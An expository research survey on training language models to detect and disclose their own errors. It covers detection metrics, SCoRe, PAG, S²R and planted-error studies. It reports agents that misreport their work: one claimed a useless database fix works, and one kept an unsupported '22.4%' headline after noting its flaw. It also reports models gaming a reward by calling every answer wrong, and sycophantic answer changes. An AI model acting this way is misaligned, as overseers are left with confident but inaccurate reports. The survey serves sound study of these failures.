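# Training language models to detect their own errors

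## What it means for a model to detect its own error, and how this is measured

Error detection, in this field, means a language model's own judgement that a particular output it has produced is wrong, such as a false date, a flawed proof, or a program that does not run. It matters most for AI agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files over many steps and then write a report for someone who usually did not watch them work. An agent can disclose a mistake in its report only if it noticed the mistake, so several research groups have tried to train models to notice more of their errors.

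*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a collection of real programming sessions. A user complained that a database had missing tables. The agent added calls to a routine that should create them, and reported that the tables would now exist before anything queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked at the routine again only after that, and found that it threw away every piece of SQL (the language of database commands) because each piece began with a comment. The agent had made the edit it reported, and nothing in the account suggests that it knew the edit was useless.

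*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to find out whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast the load on a heating and cooling system better than a neural network. The agent reported that the simple model beat the neural network by 22.4%. But the neural network had hardly learned anything, and did barely better than guessing the average every time. The agent recognized this in its written review of its own work, where it called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it left the 22.4% at the top of the abstract. The review appears further down, so the agent did disclose the problem, but a reader who stopped at the abstract would not learn of it.

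A report from an agent that missed its mistake looks much the same as one from an agent that noticed the mistake and kept quiet, since both contain a confident claim that does not hold up. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 sampled reports, but this count does not separate the two cases, which need different remedies.

### Four abilities

People often confuse four abilities: estimating a task's difficulty, detecting an error, repairing it, and disclosing it. Estimating difficulty concerns a kind of task. For example, a model might correctly predict, before it starts, that it will get about six in ten long multiplications right. Detection concerns a specific output, such as the multiplication on line 14, and the six-in-ten estimate doesn't show whether that answer is wrong. Repair means replacing the wrong output with a right one. Disclosure means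 telling the user, or whoever oversees the system, about an error the model has detected.

A model can have some of these abilities without the others. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten coding agents 73 programming tasks, each of which extended one software feature over two to ten stages. Hidden tests graded every stage, but the agents weren't told the results and kept building on their own code, including its faults. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It did notice in 50 stages, and repaired the error in 34 of them. Those 50 may have been the easy cases, but in these results the agents had much more trouble finding errors than fixing them.

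A model can also disclose an error without repairing it. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, ran nine models on long chains of programming requests and labelled a sample of the final reports. In 26% of the steps that failed, the agent named specific failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes remaining.

An agent can have evidence of an error in front of it and still not detect the error. One of the agents that Zeng and colleagues ran saw its program produce "not a number" where the documentation calls for 0, and accepted the result because the older code did the same. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case where the error was someone else's. Researchers gave a model a proof with one defective step and asked it to sign off. The runs that approved the proof had restated the defective step in its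 correct form without mentioning the change, which left no error to object to. The paper suggests, as an interpretation only, that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and never checked the one on the page.

Fei and colleagues report a figure that seems to conflict with FeatureArc's, though both can be right. In 82.5% of 800 research runs, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work and then presented the unrevised conclusion. (An AI judge counted these runs, and Fei and colleagues have less confidence in this family of labels than in the rest.) Every research run included a compulsory stage in which the agent reviewed its own report, whereas the FeatureArc agents got only the next request. The 82.5% also includes any run with at least one such flaw, even if the agent missed many others. How much a model detects seems to depend a good deal on whether it is made to check its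 work.

### The detection limit

For any given error, the chance of an honest report is the product of two other chances:

P(honest report | error) = P(detected | error) × P(disclosed | detected)

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, detects 40 of them and discloses 25 of those 40. It honestly reports 0.40 × 0.625 = 0.25 of its errors. Training it to perfect candour, so that it discloses every error it detects, would raise that share to 0.40. More training in candour could not raise it further, because the model does not detect the other 60 errors. This 40% ceiling is the detection limit, the highest share of its errors that a model could honestly report, given which ones it detects. Doubling detection without changing candour would raise the share more, to 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50.

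The formula counts only reports that identify a specific error. Ending every answer with "this may contain mistakes" doesn't count, because that warning applies to all 100 errors without identifying any of them.

The two factors are hard to measure separately in real agents. Agents named faults in 26% of failed steps, which is a rough estimate of the left-hand side of the formula because the named faults need not be the ones that made the step fail. In another 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete and named no fault. The final report alone isn't enough to tell how many of these failures the agent missed and how many it noticed but left out. Wang and colleagues get closer to the first factor by having three AI judges read the full logs of what each agent did, and a blind human check agreed with the judges on 56 of 60 stages. Taken at face value, the factor is about 5%,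 so perfectly candid agents could have reported roughly one in twenty of these earlier failures. This estimate has two limitations. The judges could detect that an agent had noticed an error only if the log contained some trace of it, and the count excludes errors that an agent caught and fixed within the same stage, so the errors that remain are the more persistent ones.

### Measuring detection

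The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the model flags as wrong. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the model also flags, since a model that flags everything catches every error. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), agents wrote programs along with checks meant to raise an alarm when the program fails. The checks missed half or more of the failures in four of five domains. Another detector in the study, which reacted to any change, raised an alarm on 52% to 69% of the units in which the program was still working.

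False alarms do the most harm when a model is usually right. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models' answers to questions and recorded whether each model changed its answer, which can be treated as an alarm. GPT-4, the most accurate of the ten, changed its wrong answers about three times as often as its right ones (30.3% against 10.4%). But about 88% of its initial answers were right, so out of 1,000 answers it would abandon about 92 of the 884 right ones and about 35 of the 116 wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

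The wording of the challenge affected how often models dropped both wrong and right answers. When asked "Are you absolutely certain about that?", they dropped an average of 30.6% of their wrong answers and 21.4% of their right ones. When told "I don't think so, are you sure?", they dropped 68.9% and 54.4%. The second challenge led models to drop more than twice as many wrong answers, but most of the increase seems to come from readiness to give in to the user (sycophancy), and very little from better knowledge of which answers were wrong.

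To measure error detection independently of how readily a model flags its answers as wrong, researchers usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It requires a confidence score for every answer. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ability to rank right answers above wrong ones is called discrimination.

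Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its actual rate of success. The expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated by grouping answers by confidence, taking the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. The best possible ECE is zero.

A model can have a perfect ECE and an AUROC no better than chance. If a model gives 100 answers, all with 60% confidence, and 60 are right, then all the answers fall into one group whose average confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so the ECE is 0. But every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The model's confidence matches its overall accuracy on the task but doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

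Here is the model beside two other invented models that also get 60 of 100 answers right. The user flags the answers with the lower confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on everything | 0 | 0.5 | none or all 40 | none or all 60 |
| 80% on 50 answers (40 right), 40% on the other 50 (20 right) | 0 | 0.71 | 30 of 40 | 20 of 60 |
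| 90% on every right answer, 80% on every wrong one | 0.38 | 1 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 |

The model in the bottom row is badly overconfident, but it is the best in the table at detecting errors. Anyone with a sample of graded answers can correct its calibration by reading "90%" as 100% and "80%" as 0%. No relabelling can give the always-60% model any discrimination, because it gives every answer the same confidence. Training for accurate confidence uses scoring rules that respond to both calibration and discrimination, as the section on RLCR explains. The middle row shows why a detection limit should be reported with a false-alarm rate, since this model can report 75% of its errors only if it also flags a third of its right answers.

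### Training terms

Most of the methods in the later sections use one of two kinds of training, or both in turn. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example outputs by adjusting it to make each next piece of the example text more probable. To teach error detection this way, they need examples in which a mistake is followed by a correct verdict on it. The model may learn the style of these examples, such as writing "wait, let me check", without learning to judge whether something is wrong.

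In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces outputs, each output is scored by a reward, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on what is rewarded. If correct final answers are rewarded, a model can score higher by getting better at the task itself, without catching any more of its errors.

A verifiable reward is a reward that a program computes by comparing an output with a known answer or by running a set of tests. It takes few resources to compute and doesn't depend on how confident the output sounds, but it covers only what the tests check. The test results can also serve as labels for detection training, in which the model is rewarded when its verdict on whether an output was wrong matches the label.

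On-policy data are training examples generated by the current version of the model being trained. They matter here because the model must detect its own errors, which change as it learns. A model trained on another model's errors, or on its own from months ago, could become good at detecting errors it does not make.

### What was known in 2022 and 2023

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured difficulty and detection separately. For detection, they had a model answer a question, showed it the answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true", which they called P(True). Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, did fairly well when the prompt included worked examples. Its probabilities were reasonably calibrated, and the answers it rated above 50% were right much more often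 than its answers overall. Without examples, P(True) mostly stayed close to 50%. Models of every size were also better at judging answers from smaller models, which is a bad sign for catching their own mistakes.

To test whether a model can judge how hard a question is for it, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" trained a model to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. The training target was the share of correct answers among 30 sampled for each of many trivia questions. On new trivia questions the AUROC was 0.864. The skill partly carried over to other tasks. Without further training, the AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Training on more kinds of task, still without GSM8K, raised the GSM8K figure to 0.752. Calibration on new tasks was often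 poor, mostly because the model was underconfident.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could use such knowledge. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again, with no outside feedback. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on GSM8K, and from 75.8% to 41.8% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix an incorrect one.

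Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, and Huang and colleagues traced some of those gains to a detail of the set-up: the procedure checked each answer against the known solution and stopped as soon as the answer was right. With that help GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K. The known solution was doing the detecting. Given perfect detection from outside, GPT-3.5 repaired about a third of its errors, and without it the model lost ground. (Some of that third is probably luck, since the set-up also gives the model more tries.)

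These results are consistent with what Kadavath and colleagues found, because a model can rank its answers better than chance and still lower its accuracy by acting on the ranking if most of the answers were right to begin with, as in the GPT-4 arithmetic above. The wording of the review prompt also affects accuracy. After one round of review, the accuracy of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when the prompt told it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt told it to verify the answer and explain. Accuracy after a second try is a poor measure of detection anyway, because a model that spots an error and replaces it with a different wrong answer scores no better than one that missed the error.

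Neither study trained a model to find errors in its own answers. Later sections describe what such training has since changed, starting with reinforcement learning on a second attempt.

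## SCoRe: reinforcement learning on a second attempt

Reinforcement learning for self-correction largely starts with SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), which Google DeepMind published in September 2024. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had a model answer a problem, then told it that there might be an error in the solution and asked it to correct the error, "if any", in a second answer. They used the same wording whether the first answer was right or wrong. During training, a program checked both answers to compute the reward, but the model never saw the result, so it had to work out for itself whether anything needed correcting.

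In one published example, n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and the model must find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7. On its first attempt, the trained model reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with a 1 before multiplying, got 24, and correctly answered 3. The second solution doesn't mention the earlier error. The model was instructed to output only the final solution, so it couldn't say whether it had looked for a mistake or found one.

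### Why imitation failed

Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples it had generated itself from MATH, a set of competition problems. They built the examples in two ways. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) keeps the two-attempt transcripts in which a wrong answer became right. Pair-SFT combines a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem, and presents the second as a correction of the first.

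The STaR model was no better on its second attempt than the untrained one (41.2% against 41.4%), and it turned even more right answers into wrong ones. This is perhaps because every example it imitated began with a wrong answer, so none showed it leaving a right answer alone. Adding examples in which both answers were right prevented most of the changes from right to wrong, but the model then fixed fewer wrong answers too. With the same addition, the Pair-SFT model scored 55.0% on both attempts, and no problem went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to give a good first answer and then repeat it with few or no edits.

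Pair-SFT also suffered from distribution shift. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model, and substantially worse at correcting its own new ones. Its errors had changed while the examples had not. (These were at least real errors. Errors that researchers plant in the text bring a further problem, which the next section covers.)

### Two stages of reinforcement learning

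Reinforcement learning deals with distribution shift, because the model always practises on answers it has just produced, but it doesn't prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both attempts improved together, the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answer. The model could earn the same reward on the training problems by improving on its first answer or by giving its best answer straight away and repeating it, and it learned to do the latter.

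SCoRe tries to block that route in two stages. Stage I rewards the second answer and penalizes any change in how the model writes its first:

objective = r₂ − β₂ × KL(first attempt, base model)

Here r₂ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for its first attempt have moved from those of the base model, which is the model before this training. The weight β₂ was 0.1 for maths, ten times the weight of the ordinary KL penalty that applies throughout. Because this larger penalty keeps the first attempt nearly unchanged, the model can raise its reward only by improving the second.

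Stage II rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress between them, so the second answer earns

r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ is the reward for the first answer. Kumar and colleagues set α to 10, which gives these payments:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 11 |
| right | right | 1 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 |
| right | wrong | −10 |

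SCoRe credits each attempt only with its own reward. The first attempt gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever happens on the second. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for getting its first answer wrong on purpose, even though the second attempt receives 11 for fixing it.

The bonus does less to teach error detection than it might appear to. Because r₁ is already fixed when the model writes its second answer, the formula, 11r₂ − 10r₁, ranks the possible second answers in the same order as r₂ alone. The bonus only changes the weight of the second attempt relative to the first attempt and the KL penalties. The model also earns nothing for noticing an error unless it corrects it.

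### Where the gain on MATH came from

Kumar and colleagues tested the models on 500 held-out MATH problems. The table includes Self-Refine, which relies on prompting without any training.

| Model | First answer right | Second answer right | Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | −1.0 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
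| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The headline result is a gain of 15.6 points in self-correction, from −11.2 to +4.4. The last two columns show where it came from:

15.6 = (5.8 − 4.6) + (15.8 − 1.4) = 1.2 + 14.4

So 14.4 of the 15.6 points come from spoiling fewer right answers. Out of 500 problems, the base model fixed 23 wrong answers and spoiled 79 right ones, while the SCoRe model fixed 29 and spoiled 7. The six extra fixes could easily be chance. The SCoRe model did have fewer wrong first answers to fix (200 against 237), so the share fixed rose somewhat more, from 9.7% to 14.5%, but 171 of its 200 wrong answers were still wrong after the second attempt.

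A model that never changes its answers will never spoil a right one, even if it can't tell which ones are right. That policy would bring the change in accuracy between attempts from −11.2 to 0, which accounts for 11.2 of the 15.6 points. The collapsed Pair-SFT model had a right-to-wrong rate of 0%, so a low rate doesn't show that a model understands what makes a response correct, though Kumar and colleagues treat it as a measure of this. The remaining 4.4 points are better evidence that SCoRe taught the model something about its answers, because a model that always repeats itself could not gain them.

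Kumar and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | First answer right | Second answer right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Reward for a single attempt only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of RL in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

Both stages seem to help, though the differences are small. Dropping the bonus lowers accuracy on the second answer by 1.8 points, or nine problems. In the single-attempt row, ordinary RL, with no practice at second attempts, moved the change in accuracy between answers from −11.2 to −2.4, which is 8.8 of the 15.6 points gained with SCoRe. Its first answer was right 61.8% of the time. Anyone choosing between the two methods would compare that with SCoRe's 64.4% on the second answer, so the practical benefit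 of training on a second attempt was 2.6 points.

### Why a second answer does not measure detection

As with the untrained models of 2023, accuracy on a second attempt doesn't show which errors the model noticed. The 171 answers that stayed wrong may include errors it missed and others it suspected but couldn't correct.

The 29 fixes don't show that the model detected its errors either. A model can ignore its first solution, redo the problem more carefully, and get the right answer without ever having judged the first one wrong. Kumar and colleagues noticed that the trained model tended to show more steps in some calculations, which would help whether or not it had spotted a mistake. There is some evidence that a second attempt helps more than another independent one. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent attempts gained 7.4 points, while using half of the solutions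 for second attempts gained 10.5. But second attempts that were simply more careful would also produce this advantage.

SCoRe's published scores on MATH would look the same whether its detection rate was close to zero or close to 100%. Measuring that rate would require asking the model whether its first answer is correct and checking its verdict.

### Code

For programming, Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of Python exercises, MBPP, and tested it on another, HumanEval. They also had the models repair faulty MBPP programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model.

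| Model | First answer right | Second answer right | Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | PaLM 2 programs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.7% | 56.7% | +3.0 | 7.9% | 4.9% | 47.3% |
| Self-Refine | 53.7% | 52.5% | −1.2 | 9.8% | 11.0% | 30.7% |
| Pair-SFT | 56.1% | 54.3% | −1.8 | 4.3% | 6.1% | 59.8% |
| SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | +12.2 | 15.2% | 3.0% | 60.6% |

On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, about four fifths of the improvement came from fixing more errors. The SCoRe model fixed 25 of its 78 wrong programs (32%), while the base model fixed 13 of 76 (17%). The SCoRe model also broke three fewer correct programs. The base model had broken few to begin with, so there was much less to gain from avoiding this than on MATH.

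One reason may be that HumanEval problems include worked examples of the expected output. In a published case, the model had to write a program that checks whether any rotation of one word appears inside another. Its first program tested the word's endings instead of its rotations, so it failed the first example in the problem statement. Tracing the program on that example would have exposed the error, and the second program was correct. MATH problems seldom offer such a check. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment didn't record what the model detected in either domain.

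The last column shows how far repair can improve without detection. Every PaLM 2 program in the test was faulty, so a model could do well without deciding whether a program needed fixing. Pair-SFT gained 12.5 points over the base model on this test, almost as much as SCoRe. But it broke more programs than it fixed when it revised its own HumanEval programs, some of which were already right. Distribution shift probably explains part of this, since Pair-SFT was not trained on its own current errors. Whatever the cause, a good score at repairing known faults is weak evidence that a model will find its own.

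### Later methods

Other groups have had mixed results with the SCoRe recipe. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) describes training runs on small models in which the first-attempt penalty grew out of control and the reward fell towards zero. It hypothesizes that small models start with too little ability to correct themselves. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) applied two-attempt training to writing code that reproduces a chart. The first attempt improved even when the training optimized only the second, which is another reason not to treat a rise in final accuracy as a rise in self-correction. In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model learned to correct mistakes after feedback from the user, so it did not have to find them itself.

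Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, measured detection separately. Their model answers a problem, writes a verdict on its answer, and tries again only if the verdict is "wrong". Training rewards right answers and accurate verdicts (a later section covers rewards for judging one's own answers). They also built their own version of SCoRe, because the original code was not public. It performed about as well as plain two-attempt RL. On MATH, a small Qwen model ended at 63.9% with SCoRe and 64.0% with the plain method, although SCoRe partly prevented the collapse into repeating answers.

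Second-attempt accuracy can be a very misleading measure of how well a model detects its own errors, as Jiang and colleagues' results with 7-billion-parameter Qwen models show. On MATH problems, SCoRe and PAG both raised accuracy by 2.0 points between the first answer and the last, SCoRe from 79.5% to 81.5% and PAG from 80.3% to 82.3%. But when asked to judge their own answers, the SCoRe model flagged 15.2% of its wrong answers and the PAG model flagged 76.4%.

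The true difference is probably smaller. The untrained model flagged only 14.3% of its wrong answers and approved 57.8% of its right ones. If every reply had contained a readable verdict, it would have flagged 42.2% of its right answers, about three times the rate for wrong ones. Many of its replies probably contained no usable verdict, and the same may be true of the SCoRe model, which was never trained to give one. The PAG figures are more trustworthy. That model approved 94.2% of its right answers, so it wrongly flagged at most 5.8% of them.

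PAG also gives a clear example of a model detecting errors it cannot repair. Out of 1,000 answers at these rates, about 197 are wrong, and the model flags about 151 of them, along with at most 47 right ones. The net gain is only 20 right answers. Even if the model spoiled 47 right answers, it fixed only 67 wrong ones, so at least 84 of the 151 detected errors stayed wrong. The final answer would not alert a user to those errors, though the model could have reported them.

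The verdicts were useful only because Jiang and colleagues rewarded them separately from the second answer. When the reward for the second answer also counted toward the verdict, the model began to call every answer wrong, because a "wrong" verdict gave it another attempt. It then flagged every correct answer along with all of its errors.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S²R*, used a similar loop of answers and verdicts, but first trained the model to imitate examples containing its own errors. In one version, the RL stage rewarded only the last answer, and the model still came to flag a larger share of its wrong answers. This makes sense because the model stops as soon as it approves an answer, so it loses the reward if it misses an error. In SCoRe, the model always makes a second attempt, so it never has to state whether its first answer is right.

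The S²R training used only maths problems, and Ma and colleagues then tested the model on four other kinds of task. Compared with the imitation stage alone, RL raised accuracy from 58.1% to 61.6% on logic puzzles and from 48.0% to 50.9% on predicting what code does, but only from 49.8% to 50.0% on science and engineering questions. They measured answer accuracy on these tasks, not detection, so the gains could come from better reasoning alone. PAG's tests covered only maths.

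In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) tested SCoRe itself on a wider range of tasks, using it to train two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. Across nine benchmarks, including general knowledge, science, code and murder mysteries, average first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma. To isolate judgement, they gave every version of a model the same first answers, taken from the untrained model, and the same opposing arguments from an outside model. For cases where exactly one side was right, they calculated an AUROC for switching, which measures whether a model abandons wrong first answers more readily than right ones. SCoRe raised Qwen's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.79 against one outside model and from 0.65 to 0.67 against another.

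That is almost no improvement in discrimination, on tasks where SCoRe did improve the answers. The test differs slightly from the one SCoRe trains for, because an opposing argument points to a possible error and the SCoRe instruction doesn't. The retraining was also short, with 250 steps for Qwen compared with 3,000 in the original maths run.

Abbasloo and Cheng got better results with their own method. The model answers, argues against its answer, judges whether the answer supported by that argument is correct, and answers again. Training rewards a correct judgment as well as correct answers. The two AUROCs for Qwen rose to 0.88 and 0.74, so the model became better at telling which first answers to give up. It also became harder to persuade. When the first outside model objected, Qwen kept 78% of its correct answers, up from 31%, but it also kept its answer in 27% of the cases where the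 objection was correct, up from 3%.

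## Planted errors as a test and as training data

A model's real errors are hard to study because researchers have to wait for the model to make them and then find them, and a model that misses one may lack the knowledge to recognize it. Many researchers use planted errors, mistakes they insert into text that the model then treats as its own. They know where each error is and what should have been there, and they can make as many as they need. But SCoRe's imitation-trained models did badly even when the only difference was between their own old errors and their new ones, so it is doubtful that planted errors can substitute for real ones.

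### The blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains both a question and a wrong answer to it, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the wrong answer stands at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. The score is the share of items on which the model ends up with the right answer, and the "blind spot" compares the two versions:

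blind spot = 1 − (score with the error in the model's reply ÷ score with the error in the user's message)

When errors were planted in school maths solutions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.2% if the error was in the user's message and 1.9% if it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop between the two scores, was 97% (1 − 1.9/65.2). The average blind spot was 64.5% across three sets of questions and fourteen open models, all answering without long reasoning. Tsui could test only two closed models, both since superseded, because few let a user write the start of the reply. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On trivial questions, Sonnet 4 scored 99.7% with the error in the user's message and 42.7% with it in its own reply.

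Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%, without any training. The table gives average scores for the fourteen open models.

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths, planted errors | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
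| Harder maths, real errors by another model | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui concludes that the models have the ability to correct these errors but don't activate it, and attributes this to the data used to train them after pretraining. In five common instruction datasets, the median example contained no correction markers (words such as "wait", "but" and "hold on"). In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning models also had little or no blind spot.

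To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The blind spot fell by 76%, even though over 98% of the examples weren't about maths. The formula slightly overstates the improvement. On the school maths problems, the model's score with the error in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but its score with the error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also shrinks the blind spot. With the original 65.2% in the formula, the new blind spot would be 44% instead of 35%.

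Tsui also changed the models' internal activity directly. Tsui averaged the difference between a model's internal state after an error in its own reply and its state after the same error in the user's message, then subtracted a multiple of that average while the model processed its own error. This raised Llama's result from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. "Wait" barely moved the internal state in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

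This is good evidence that the position of an error affects whether a model corrects it, but weaker evidence about whether the model detects it. Every item contains an error, so a model that abandoned whatever came before "Wait", right or wrong, would score very well. Moving the error to the user's message also makes the model start a new reply, whereas after "The answer is 3" in its own reply it can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these effects, and doesn't claim that the model recognises its own authorship. As with SCoRe's second attempts, a right answer may also come from solving the problem again rather than from noticing the error.

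### Real errors in the same test

A planted error is often one that the model would never have made. To test models on errors they did make, Tsui took mistakes that three small models had left uncorrected in their own answers and put them in the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65.2% of the planted school maths errors in this position, but only 9.9% of its real maths errors. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 89.5% and 6.4%. The real errors came from harder problems on average, but when Tsui left out the two hardest sources, the models still corrected only about 12% of the real errors.

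These low rates show how little the 64.5% reveals about everyday mistakes. Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch, and makes no claim about the rest, because the model may not have known that they were errors. The word "Wait" can't supply missing knowledge. (The figures aren't a detection limit either, since the score counts only corrections.)

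### A mathematical account

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot from the way a model's internal state changes as it writes. They treat an error as a small disturbance to that state. For each step of writing, a matrix describes how the disturbance passes to the next step, and they multiply these matrices together. The spectral radius of the product, ρ, shows whether a disturbance grows when the product is applied repeatedly (ρ above 1) or dies away (ρ below 1). They claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ ≥ 1, and that a marker such as "Wait" works exactly when κ, the relative size of its effect on the state, satisfies

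κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The stated assumptions for these two results are mild. Each step can amplify a disturbance only by a bounded amount, the state changes by addition, as in transformers, and the largest eigenvalue of the product is not repeated. But the proof also makes the much stronger assumption that an error in the user's message is fixed text while an error in the model's reply is a disturbance to its state. In Tsui's test, both are fixed text. The proof also assumes that a growing disturbance is harder to detect, though the opposite seems just as plausible.

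The condition for markers fails when ρ is above 1, which is where the theory predicts a blind spot. The right-hand side is then negative, so any marker should work. Petrova and Vejsiu call the condition "vacuous" in this range and say that the model would first need reinforcement learning, but "Wait" worked without any. To reproduce the "Wait" result, they set ρ to 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot, although they measured 1.31 and 1.22 in the two text models that had one. Their proof also derives that κ must be below the threshold, then concludes that it must be above it. They report that ρ predicts measured blind-spot rates with a typical error of 3.2%, but the theorem only predicts whether a blind spot exists, and the predicted rates come from a line fitted to the data. ρ and the rates may be correlated, but the theory doesn't explain why.

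### Training on planted errors

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to use planted errors to teach models to correct themselves. They borrowed the idea from self-driving cars, whose developers can nudge a simulated car off course during training so that it learns to steer back. They used three small models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and the tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers step by step and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles.

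Wu and colleagues trained one copy of each model only on correct worked solutions. They trained a second copy on a mixture in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four planted errors. In one example, a wrongly carried digit changed 9872 + 86380 = 96252 to 9872 + 86380 = 106252. The next line was "Ah! I made a mistake", followed by the correct step. They masked the wrong step from the loss, so the model could read it but wasn't trained to write it.

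The planted errors did little for accuracy. In multiplication, the gains were under 5 points for all three models. In Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained about 10 points and Gemma gained nothing.

To measure detection, Wu and colleagues cut off each solution just after its first error and let the error-trained model continue. Some of the errors were planted. Others were real errors made by the copy trained on correct solutions, so they were not strictly the tested model's own. In Sudoku, Qwen flagged 94% of the planted errors and 8% of the real ones. In multiplication, Gemma flagged 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the real ones.

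The best result was Qwen's in multiplication, where it flagged all of the planted errors and 78% of the real ones. It corrected 99% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, so out of every 100 real errors, it flagged 38 without fixing them. In a quarter of the failed corrections, or about 15 of the 60, it wrote "Ah! I made a mistake" and then repeated the wrong step. Wu and colleagues write that the model "almost always" repeats a step that it flags but doesn't correct, which is hard to reconcile with 15 out of 38.

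The 78% matters more than the 40% for honest reporting, but Wu and colleagues didn't count how often the model flagged correct steps, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

The researchers' preferred explanation for the method's failure is distribution shift between the planted errors and the real ones. The wrong steps themselves don't account for this shift. In a check on multiplication, the researchers took 100 real errors from each model and generated 10,000 planted errors at the same point in each solution. The exact real error turned up at least once in 95% to 99% of cases. They also considered whether the method failed because checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it, but detection of real errors was also very poor in Sudoku, where a move is easy to check.

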